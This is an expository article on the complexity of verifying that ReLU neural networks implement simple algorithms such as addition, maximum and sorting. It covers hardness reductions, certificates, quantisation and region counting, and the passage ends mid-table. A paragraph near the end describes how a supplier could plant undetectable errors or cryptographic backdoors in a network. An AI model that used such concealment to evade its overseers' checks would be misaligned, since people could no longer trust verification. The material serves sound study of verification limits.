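# Computational limits on verifying that neural networks implement simple algorithms

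## What it means to check that a network computes a known algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on examples, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers sometimes have reason to think it is a familiar one, such as adding, sorting, or picking the largest of several numbers. Verification means checking whether they are right. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, sets limits on how far verification can go.

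In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest. A computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs in a moment and list any errors.

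Modern computers ordinarily use 64-bit integers, which form 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion pairs a second would need more than ten trillion years to test them all. Checking that a network adds 64-bit integers correctly therefore requires reasoning about the network as well as running it, and that reasoning also takes computation.

Checking that a network computes a known algorithm requires a specification, which is the algorithm or function the network is supposed to compute. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives as examples that a network computes the maximum of its inputs, sorts them, or picks the same class as a larger network. Most uses of neural networks have no such specification. For example, nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog. For arithmetic and sorting, the correct answer is never in dispute,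 so any remaining difficulty comes from the checking itself.

### Four claims

The sentence "this network computes addition" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

Functional equivalence means that the network and the specification give the same output on every allowed input. Checking it first requires defining "allowed" and "same". The modular-addition network accepts only the numbers 0 to 112. It outputs 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the user takes the answer with the highest score. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "same" for networks of this kind: each output is within a small distance ε of its counterpart, or only the top-ranked output agrees. Modular addition requires only that the top-ranked output agree. For a network that returns a real number, a tolerance usually makes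 sense.

A weaker claim is that the network agrees with the algorithm on most inputs, where "most" refers to some probability distribution. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, measure this by the truth-table error, the probability that the network is wrong on a string of bits drawn uniformly at random. The error is zero if the network is functionally equivalent to the algorithm, but it can be tiny even if they are not equivalent. For example, suppose one function outputs 1 only if all 128 input bits are 1, and another always outputs 0. They differ on one input in 2^128, which random testing will almost never find. The choice of distribution also matters. Pairs of numbers below one billion make up less than one in 10^20 of all pairs of 64-bit integers, but they cover most sums that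 people actually do. An adder could fail on every one of these pairs and still have a truth-table error of practically zero.

A network implements an algorithm if it computes the same function and its internal steps correspond to the algorithm's steps. Nanda and colleagues made this claim about their network, which in their account turns each number into rotations of a circle at five "key frequencies", combines the rotations with trigonometric identities, and reads the sum off the result. Erasing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while erasing the other 95% slightly improved it. Testing all 12,769 pairs could not have shown that the network uses rotations, because a stored table of answers would produce the same outputs.

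Finally, someone may claim that the network, or a circuit found inside it, is the smallest possible. This claim concerns all the smaller networks that might exist, as well as the one at hand. A network can be correct on every input and still be far larger than it needs to be. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) explains that small circuits appeal to people who study the inner workings of networks because they want descriptions short enough to use.

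### What the checker has to work with

A checker with query access can only choose inputs and observe outputs. To be certain that the network is functionally equivalent to the algorithm, the checker must try every input, because the network might fail on any input left untested. Choosing inputs more cleverly does not help unless the checker already knows something about the network.

A checker who has the weights knows, in principle, everything about the function. Bollig shows that for networks of the simple kind defined below, an algorithm exists that always stops with the correct verdict, provided the specification consists of linear inequalities joined by logical words such as "and", "not" and "for all". The maximum function and sorting both fit that format, so the obstacle to checking them from the weights is the amount of computation required. The proof rewrites each layer of the network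 as a set of inequalities, which turns the whole question into a statement of pure logic.

In the third situation, the checker has the weights and a proposed explanation, such as the account of rotations on a circle. The checker then only has to confirm that the explanation fits the weights and yields the right outputs, which may take far less effort than discovering why the network works. If a machine can check the argument with much less computation than trying every input, the argument is a compact proof. But explanations of trained networks tend to be approximate. The trigonometric formula of Nanda and colleagues accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and a guarantee would have to show that the remaining 5% never changes the top-ranked answer.

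### Networks and circuits

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) defines a network with ℓ layers as having ℓ − 1 hidden layers of such units and an output layer that only forms weighted sums and adds a bias. A 3-layer network therefore has two hidden layers. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also count the inputs as a layer, so they would call the same network a 4-layer one. A network's width is the number of units in its largest hidden layer, and its size is the total number of hidden units. These definitions leave out attention, which the modular-addition transformer also uses, but as Adolfi and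 colleagues note, plain layered networks are a component of transformers.

Having the weights does not make the function visible. Bollig prints two 2-layer networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three hidden units. The first computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms together equal x₂, so the output is x₁ if x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise, which is the maximum. The second network, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, approximates the maximum on some inputs but not others. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, which suggests that it computes the maximum with a little noise. But for −5 and −3, all three hidden units output 0, so the network returns its final bias, 0.07, instead of the maximum, −3.

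A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, without loops, that works on zeros and ones. Its size is its number of gates. ReLU units can imitate all three gates, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show. For inputs that are 0 or 1:

- NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)
- x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- x₁ OR x₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂))

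The formula for OR takes two units and uses the fact that "at least one is 1" means the same as "not both are 0". A single unit cannot compute OR. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 0 only if its bias b is zero or less, and it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 only if each weight is 1 − b. When both inputs are 1, the output is then 2 − b, which is at least 2 instead of the required 1.

An AND of n inputs works the same way, with n − 1 subtracted from the sum. If some of its weights are −1 and the bias is adjusted to match, the unit outputs 1 on one particular string of bits and 0 on all others. Adding one such unit to a correct 64-bit adder can make it wrong on just one of the 2^128 possible input pairs, and a checker with only query access would have to query that exact pair to find the error.

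Adding two single bits is a small example that illustrates all of these notions. It has two outputs, a carry (1 if both inputs are 1) and a sum bit (1 if exactly one of them is). A circuit of four gates computes the carry as x₁ AND x₂ and the sum bit as (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT carry. Translating the circuit gate by gate gives a 4-layer ReLU network with seven hidden units: two for the OR, three for the other gates, and two that pass the carry along to the output. But a network with only two hidden units gives the same answers. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Then h₂ is the carry and h₁ − 2h₂ is the sum bit.

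Both networks are functionally equivalent to the specification, but only the seven-unit network follows the steps of the four-gate circuit. In the two-unit network, h₁ is 2 when both inputs are 1, but a wire in a Boolean circuit can carry only 0 or 1.

The seven-unit network is minimal, meaning that switching off any unit or group of units makes some output wrong. The minimum network, meaning the smallest that computes the same function, has only two units. If the last hidden layer had one unit, every possible pair of outputs would lie on a straight line, but the pairs that bit addition produces, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), do not. Without hidden units, the outputs would be weighted sums plus a bias, which cannot give the carry.

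Checking whether parts of a network can be removed requires considering groups of units as well as single ones. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Deleting either unit alone changes the output, but deleting both does not. Wurm uses "minimal" for the smallest network, while Adolfi and colleagues use it for a network with no removable part.

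### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Computing a ReLU network's output on one input is in P because it takes a single pass through the layers.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, calls the prototypical problem of its kind. The input is a logical formula, an AND of many clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. It is easy to check whether a given assignment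 does so, though finding one that does may take a lot of work.

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function. An input on which they disagree proves that the answer is no, but no comparably short proof of a "yes" is known in general. When inputs are real numbers, such an input might take too many digits to write down, so the certificate in Wurm's proof instead records whether each unit is active or outputs 0. Both networks reduce to linear formulas on the inputs that produce this pattern, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether the networks differ on any of those inputs.

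The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Sigma-2, contains problems of the form "is there an object that works for every input?" The question of whether any smaller network computes the same function as a given one has this form. Wurm shows that this problem is in Sigma-2 with a two-step procedure that guesses a smaller network and then checks that it is equivalent to the original. Checking equivalence is a coNP problem even when the guess is correct, which is why researchers believe that Sigma-2 contains problems harder than any in NP.

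A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and network equivalence is coNP-complete. Hardness is common for networks partly because the gate formulas above translate any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network in polynomial time, so a question that is hard to answer about circuits is usually hard to answer about networks. Even simple specifications can be hard to check. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with three hidden units outputs 0 on every string of bits.

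Sometimes a problem's difficulty depends on one quantity that stays small in practice. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, apart from a factor that depends only on that quantity. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Vertex Cover asks for k points that touch every line, and an algorithm solves it in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. For k = 10 the extra factor is 1,024, however large the graph. Clique asks for k points all joined to one another. The obvious method tries every set of k points, and with 1,000 points and k = 10 there are more than 10^23 sets. Researchers believe that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. It is complete for W[1], the lowest class of the W-hierarchy, and the higher classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain problems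 that are probably harder still. For neural networks, the quantity is often the number of inputs or layers.

### What a hardness theorem says about one network

If P equalled NP, then NP, coNP and Sigma-2 would all collapse into P, and most of the hardness results for networks would no longer rule out efficient algorithms. Nearly all researchers expect P and NP to differ, but the question was still open as of December 2026. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), said that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, an algorithm announced by OpenAI refuted it. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. However, precise lower bounds that assumed ETH, including some in Froese and colleagues, now rest on a false assumption.

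Even a hardness theorem that rests on no doubtful assumptions would concern the worst case over all networks as they grow. It would rule out a single algorithm that is both correct and fast on every network. It would not imply that any particular network is hard to check, and it would not apply at all to a single network with a finite list of inputs, such as the one for addition modulo 113. The hard cases also need not resemble networks that training produces. For instance, the proof about three hidden units starts from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, and builds a network around those numbers.

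Results about growth can also matter only at sizes that no computer will ever handle. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm for 3-SAT amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a longer formula. An NP-hard problem can also be easy in most of the cases that arise in practice. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Adolfi and colleagues suggest, but did not carry out, a study of the weights of trained networks to look for structure that separates the tractable cases from the intractable ones.

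## Deciding whether a network computes a given function

The problem is to decide, given a network's weights and a specification f, whether the network computes f on every input. An algorithm that always answered this quickly and correctly could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. The proof starts with a network that computes f and a 3-SAT formula, then adds units to the network that make its output differ from f on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

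### Building a formula into a correct network

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. An assignment violates a clause if it makes all three parts of the clause false. For example, only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 violates the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The unit

v = ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 on that assignment and 0 on every other, because each true part of the clause subtracts 1. Put one such unit for each of the m clauses in the first hidden layer, and in the second hidden layer put

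g = ReLU(1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)).

If an assignment satisfies every clause, all the v's are 0 and g is 1. If it violates at least one, the sum is 1 or more and g is 0.

Adding g to the output of a network that computes f gives a network that outputs f(x) + g(x). This sum equals f(x) on every string of bits if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment. When the network for f has more than two hidden layers, one extra unit per layer carries g to the output unchanged, since g is never negative. The construction takes polynomial time, so a fast equivalence checker would give a fast test for formulas without a satisfying assignment. Recognising those formulas is coNP-complete, so deciding functional equivalence is coNP-hard. The proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

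Three variables are enough to illustrate the construction. Exactly eight clauses use each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ once, and each of the eight possible inputs violates one of them.

| Input x₁x₂x₃ | Clause it violates | Unit for that clause |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) |
| 001 | x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) |
| 010 | x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) |
| 011 | x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − x₁ − 1) |
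| 100 | not x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) |
| 101 | not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − 1) |
| 110 | not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) |
| 111 | not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) |

Let f be the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃, a number from 0 to 3. With all eight clauses, each input makes exactly one v equal 1, so g is always 0 and the network adds correctly. Without the last clause, the input 111 violates no clause, so g becomes 1. The network then returns 4 instead of 3 on that input but is still correct on the other seven.

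Testing all eight inputs is easy, but larger formulas make exhaustive testing infeasible. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses adds only 1,201 units to the network but raises the number of inputs to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. If the formula has a single satisfying assignment, the network is wrong on just one of them. A checker can read the whole formula from the weights of the first hidden layer, but each unit in that layer involves only three of the 300 bits, and finding the input that causes the error means solving the formula. In the earlier example of an AND unit attached to a 64-bit adder, reading the weights was enough, because the unit's weights specify the one input that triggers the error. Programs called SAT solvers can solve many formulas with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, but no known algorithm solves all formulas efficiently as they grow.

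The network differs from its specification by g whatever f is, whether addition, sorting or the constant function 0, so a simple and fully understood specification does not make the worst case easier. Allowing a tolerance does not help either, because one can multiply g by 1,000 before adding it. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that equivalence up to a tolerance ε is coNP-complete. For networks where only the top-ranked output counts, *Revisiting Differential Verification* shows that finding a disagreement is NP-complete. That case needs a separate proof because a disagreement requires some other output to be strictly larger, and the usual reduction only produces differences of at least ε.

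### Inputs that are real numbers

The construction so far works only if every input is 0 or 1. If x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1/2, all eight units in the table output 0. Then g is 1 even though the formula has no satisfying assignment, so over the real numbers the network does not compute the sum.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a network without this defect. For each variable x it computes two signals:

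- true signal: 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)
- false signal: 2 ReLU(1/2 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

The true signal rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, and the false signal rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 1/2 down to 0. At most one of them is positive. For each clause, the next layer adds the three signals that would make the clause true and caps the sum at 1. The output is the total over all clauses. When the input is a string of bits, this total is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other real input, the total is no larger than it would be after rounding each variable to 0 or 1.

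If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the total never exceeds m − 1 on any real input, so an extra unit, ReLU(total − (m − 1)), always outputs 0. If some assignment satisfies them all, the unit outputs 1 on that assignment. Adding this unit to a network for f proves that equivalence is coNP-hard over all real inputs too, but the construction requires a third hidden layer.

Froese and colleagues proved a hardness result that covers nearly every specification at once and needs only two hidden layers. It appeared in a 2026 conference paper, which they extended that September. Suppose that networks with ℓ ≥ 3 layers can compute a family of functions, one for each number of inputs d, and that an algorithm can write down these networks in time polynomial in d. Then it is coNP-hard to decide whether a given ℓ-layer network with d inputs computes the family's function. The proof again uses addition,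 adding ℓ-layer networks for which it is hard to tell whether the output is 0 everywhere to the family's networks. They also measure how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs and layers.

The theorem fixes the number of layers in advance, which excludes the usual network for the maximum of n numbers. That network keeps the larger of each pair in every round, so it gets deeper as n grows. The addition argument still applies, because extra units can carry the hard part through the remaining layers. It also applies to sorting, so checking a network against either specification is still hard.

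### Why networks with two layers are easier

When the given network and the specification's network each have only one hidden layer, checking whether they are equal on all real inputs takes polynomial time. The checker subtracts the specification's network from the given one, which produces another network with one hidden layer, and tests whether its output is 0 everywhere.

A unit's contribution, c · ReLU(w·x + b), is linear on either side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three) and bends along it. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, because most points of one hyperplane lie off all the others, and near such a point every other unit is linear. The checker can therefore group the units that share a hyperplane and test each group separately. The units in a group can be written as cᵢ · ReLU(λᵢ(u·x + β)) with the same u and β, and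 their bends cancel exactly when the sum of cᵢ|λᵢ| is 0. If the bends cancel in every group, the difference is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and evaluating it at d + 1 suitable points shows whether it is 0.

For example, here are two networks for the maximum of two numbers:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

Subtracting the second network from the first leaves six units on three lines, x₁ = x₂, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Each line has one unit with coefficient 1 and one with coefficient −1, so all the bends cancel. The remaining terms, (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁, sum to 0, so the two networks are equivalent. This check requires trying only the few pairs of numbers needed for the last step.

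This method fails when the network has a second hidden layer. With one hidden layer and at least two inputs, any bend that does not cancel extends to infinity, so an error cannot be confined to a small region. A unit in the second layer receives inputs that already bend, so the boundary where it switches on can change direction repeatedly and enclose a small region. The network can then be 0 everywhere except inside that region.

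For two-layer networks, only equality is easy to decide. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a 2-layer network h with a single output satisfies h(x) ≤ 0 on every input. This holds for any set of allowed inputs that contains a solid region, however small, so the difficulty does not come from a complicated input set. The result also explains why deciding equality becomes hard at three layers. ReLU(h) is 0 everywhere exactly when h is never positive, so adding one unit in a second hidden layer turns the inequality question into an equality question.

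Restricting the inputs to strings of bits makes even 2-layer equality hard. Choose whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a target B, and let t = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − B. The expression

ReLU(t + 1) − 2 ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1)

is 1 when t is 0, and 0 at every other whole number. Froese and colleagues use spikes of this shape for other purposes. On strings of bits t is always whole, so the network outputs 0 on all of them exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to B. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers can have many digits. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target 12, the network is 0 on all sixteen strings. With the target 11 it outputs 1 on the string 1010, because 3 + 8 = 11.

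Over the real numbers, the polynomial-time test correctly rejects both networks because their bends do not cancel, but this result doesn't help someone who only cares about bits. The problem would still be easy if the inputs were restricted to a solid box, because the checker could ignore the hyperplanes that miss the box and test the rest as before. The difficulty arises when the inputs are isolated points, as they are in integer addition.

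### Errors have short proofs

Anyone with a satisfying assignment for the 300-variable formula can quickly convince a sceptic that the network is wrong by running it on that assignment.

A person who knows that the network is right may have no comparable proof to show. Proving that f + g equals f means proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and nobody knows how to write short proofs of that for all formulas. If such proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Some networks still have short proofs. Suppose the 1,200 clauses include all eight from the table above. Every input violates one of those eight, so g is always 0, regardless of the other 297 variables and 1,192 clauses. A checker who is told which eight units represent those clauses can confirm this by reading only those units.

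Over the real numbers, even the short proof of an error takes some care, and the first published argument was flawed. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier for ReLU networks, claimed that a closely related problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that also meets given linear conditions. They argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess the input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this works only if some suitable input has a reasonably short description, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead records which ReLU units are active, like the certificate for inequivalent networks described earlier.

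The hardness half of the 2017 proof also had a gap. Its 3-SAT construction had to keep each real input x close to 0 or 1, so it required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including 1/2. Sälzer and Lange repaired this step too.

The first gap recurred after it was discovered. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification*, the 2021 proof for equivalence up to a tolerance has the same flaw in its argument for membership in NP. Wurm's 2024 proof that exact equivalence is coNP-complete avoids the flaw by recording which units are active. Two years later, Wurm observed that all these certificate arguments are special cases of a theorem about the logic of real addition that Sontag proved in 1985.

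### Networks that round

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every operation. A network whose weights come from such a format is called quantised, and it has finitely many possible inputs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output is still NP-complete for these networks when linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs. The problem remains hard despite rounding because the 3-SAT construction uses only numbers like 0, 1/2 and 1, which every sensible format stores exactly, and sums no larger than the number of clauses. Quantisation also simplifies the certificate, because inputs have a fixed length and the violating input itself is therefore enough, as Katz and colleagues had wanted.

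Specifications for arithmetic often refer to individual bits, for example to define when addition produces a carry. Alsmann and colleagues find that the problem remains NP-complete with such specifications if the network is already in the format it will run in. The complexity can rise if the number of bits is specified separately, because "one million bits" takes only a few symbols to write but describes inputs a million bits long. For fixed-point numbers, the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For general floating-point numbers, it is at least that hard, and its exact complexity is open. With linear specifications, specifying the bit width separately does not change the complexity. The new results show that quantisation alone does not raise the complexity of verification to PSPACE, contrary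 to what some readers of earlier work had concluded.

A guarantee proved for exact arithmetic can fail on the machine that runs the network, because the machine rounds numbers.

### Are the hard networks artificial?

The construction encodes a 3-SAT formula in a network with weights of exactly 1 and −1, and it works because the units line up perfectly. People don't train networks to encode such formulas, and training produces irregular weights. If the hardness depended on perfect alignment, a little random noise would remove it, and the theorems would have little relevance to real networks.

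Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examines this possibility using smoothed analysis. An adversary picks a network, random noise shifts every weight and bias independently, and the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise. The same method had earlier explained why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite being very slow in the worst case. For ReLU networks, no verifier that is always correct can have polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which few researchers expect. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

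The network f + g from the start of this section would not have been enough for the proof, because its error has size 1 however many clauses there are, while the combined effect of noise on all the units grows with their number and eventually exceeds the error. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. A formula with m clauses is converted into a network with four ReLU units per clause. The network's largest output on inputs between 0 and 1 is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 if it is of the other kind, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at the stated level it is smaller than the margin, and it changes the right answer with probability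 at most e^(−m/8).

Simulations show the mechanism using copies of the eight-clause formula from the table and of a satisfiable formula of the same size. At a noise level of 0.042, the answer stayed correct about 70% of the time with one copy and 99% of the time with 128 copies together. In a second set of runs, where only one copy contained the unavoidable violation, the noise level at which the proof's bound guaranteed the answer in half of the trials fell from about 0.001 for one copy to less than 0.00001 for 128.

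This shows that irregular weights are not enough to make verification easy. It is much weaker evidence about trained networks, as Soltanalian says, because the network was constructed and then had noise added. The theorem also concerns whether an output stays below a threshold, rather than exact equality with a specification. Noise would almost certainly destroy exact equality, so for irregular weights it makes more sense to ask whether the network stays within a tolerance or ranks the right answer first.

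Sälzer and Lange show that their verification problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They separately show the same for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). If trained networks are easier to verify, it must be because training affects the weights in some more specific way than these restrictions do.

Checking is easier when few units switch between active and inactive on the allowed inputs. If only 20 do, a checker can go through all 2^20 patterns, about a million, and solve a linear program for each. This helps when the question concerns small changes to a single input, since most units may then stay as they are. It is less likely to help with a claim that the network computes an algorithm, because that claim covers the whole input range. A unit that never switches in that range always outputs 0 or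 always outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's nonlinearity comes from the units that do switch, and each of these can double the number of patterns to check.

Assuming that P and NP differ, worst-case theorems establish that every verification tool must sometimes be slow, wrong or unable to answer, but they do not determine how hard any particular trained network is to check. A tool running out of time on a trained adder is no evidence that the adder is faulty. Good behaviour is also no evidence that a network is easy to check, because f + g can agree with f on every input anyone will ever try.

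The objection also depends on the network having been honestly trained. Someone who wants to plant an error can pick an assignment and then write only clauses that it satisfies. They then know an input on which the network is wrong, and the checker may be unable to find it. As Wurm recounts, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved a stronger result for a different construction. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient test distinguishes it from an honestly trained one. Their theorem applies to typical cases of that construction, while coNP-hardness guarantees only that some hard cases exist.

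## How the cost grows with inputs, depth and repeated steps

One method can check any ReLU network exactly, and it always finishes. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula on each. The checker lists the regions and compares the network with its specification on one region at a time. The time this takes depends mainly on the number of inputs and layers.

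### Listing the regions

The two-unit network for OR, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)), divides the plane of real inputs into three regions. The inner unit switches on or off along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Above that line, the inner unit outputs 0, so the network returns 1. Below it, the inner unit outputs 1 − x₁ − x₂, so the outer unit receives x₁ + x₂ and switches on or off along a second line, x₁ + x₂ = 0. The network therefore returns x₁ + x₂ between the two lines and 0 below the second.

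The general algorithm, set out by Froese and colleagues, also works through one hidden layer at a time. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, and together these hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. Within a cell, the same units stay active, so every unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These sums define new hyperplanes, which cut the cell into smaller pieces. The algorithm solves a linear program for each candidate piece to test whether it exists, and discards those that do not. After the last hidden layer, it has a complete list of regions and the linear formula that the network computes on each.

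To compare the network with a specification, the checker first subtracts a network for the specification, then lists the regions of the difference. On each region, linear programs find the largest and smallest values of the difference. If both are 0 on every region, the network and the specification compute the same function. If they all lie between −ε and ε, the two agree within the tolerance ε.

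The running time depends on how many regions there can be. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier ones and adds at most k regions, so n lines make at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions. With d inputs, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^d. Each further hidden layer can cut every existing region into on the order of n^d pieces, so an ℓ-layer network of width n has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Each region takes polynomial time to process, so the total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the number of bits needed to describe the network.

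For a 3-layer network of width 100 with two inputs, the formula gives 100⁴, or 100 million regions. The exact count for lines gives a smaller upper limit of 5,051 regions after the first hidden layer and 5,051², about 25.5 million, after the second. A computer that checked a thousand regions a second would finish in about seven hours. With 20 inputs, the formula gives 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰ regions. The exact count is again lower, about 5 × 10⁴¹, but checking that many could take more than 10²⁵ years even at a billion regions a second.

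These are upper limits, and a particular network may have far fewer regions. The specification can set a lower limit. Sorting 20 numbers requires a different rearrangement for each of their 20! possible orders, so any network that sorts them has at least 20! regions, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. By contrast, the maximum of 20 numbers has only 20 linear pieces, one for each number that can be the largest.

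If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, verification takes time polynomial in the number of units. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proved this earlier for networks with one hidden layer and for "two-level lattice" networks, which combine linear functions through minimums and maximums. The paper also notes that a deep network can have exponentially more linear pieces than units. A two-level lattice network for the same function then has to be exponentially larger, so verifying it instead may save no time, even though the check is fast relative to that network's size.

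A simple example is the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying t 30 times, each time to the previous output, takes 60 units in 30 hidden layers, and the resulting function has 2³⁰ (more than a billion) linear pieces between 0 and 1.

If the input is d bits, running the network on all 2^d possible inputs is simpler than listing its regions. For 20 bits, this takes about a million runs. Listing regions is useful when the inputs are real numbers.

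### Finding a clique with a few inputs

For any fixed d, n^d is a polynomial, but its exponent grows with d. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would confine d to a separate factor, so the exponent of n would stay fixed. Such an algorithm exists for the related problem of deciding whether a 2-layer network ever gives the same output for two different inputs, and its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. Froese and colleagues resolved the open problem of whether one exists for verification by showing that none does unless Clique is also fixed-parameter tractable.

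Froese and colleagues start their proof from the Multicoloured Clique problem. Each point of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether k points, one of each colour, are all joined to one another. They turn the graph into a 2-layer network with k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value represents the point chosen for that colour.

An example graph has six points, two in each of three colours. The red points are numbered 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so the sum identifies the pair. The graph has six lines: 1–4, 1–13, 4–21, 2–8, 2–21 and 8–21.

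The network adds up 12 narrow spikes of height 1, each made from three ReLU units, for 36 units in all. Six spikes test whether each input is the number of a point of the right colour. The other six test whether the sum of two inputs matches a line. For example, the sum of the red and green inputs has spikes at 5 (for the line 1–4) and 10 (for the line 2–8).

| Red, green and blue inputs | Inputs that match a point | Pairs that match a line | Output |
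|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 21 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
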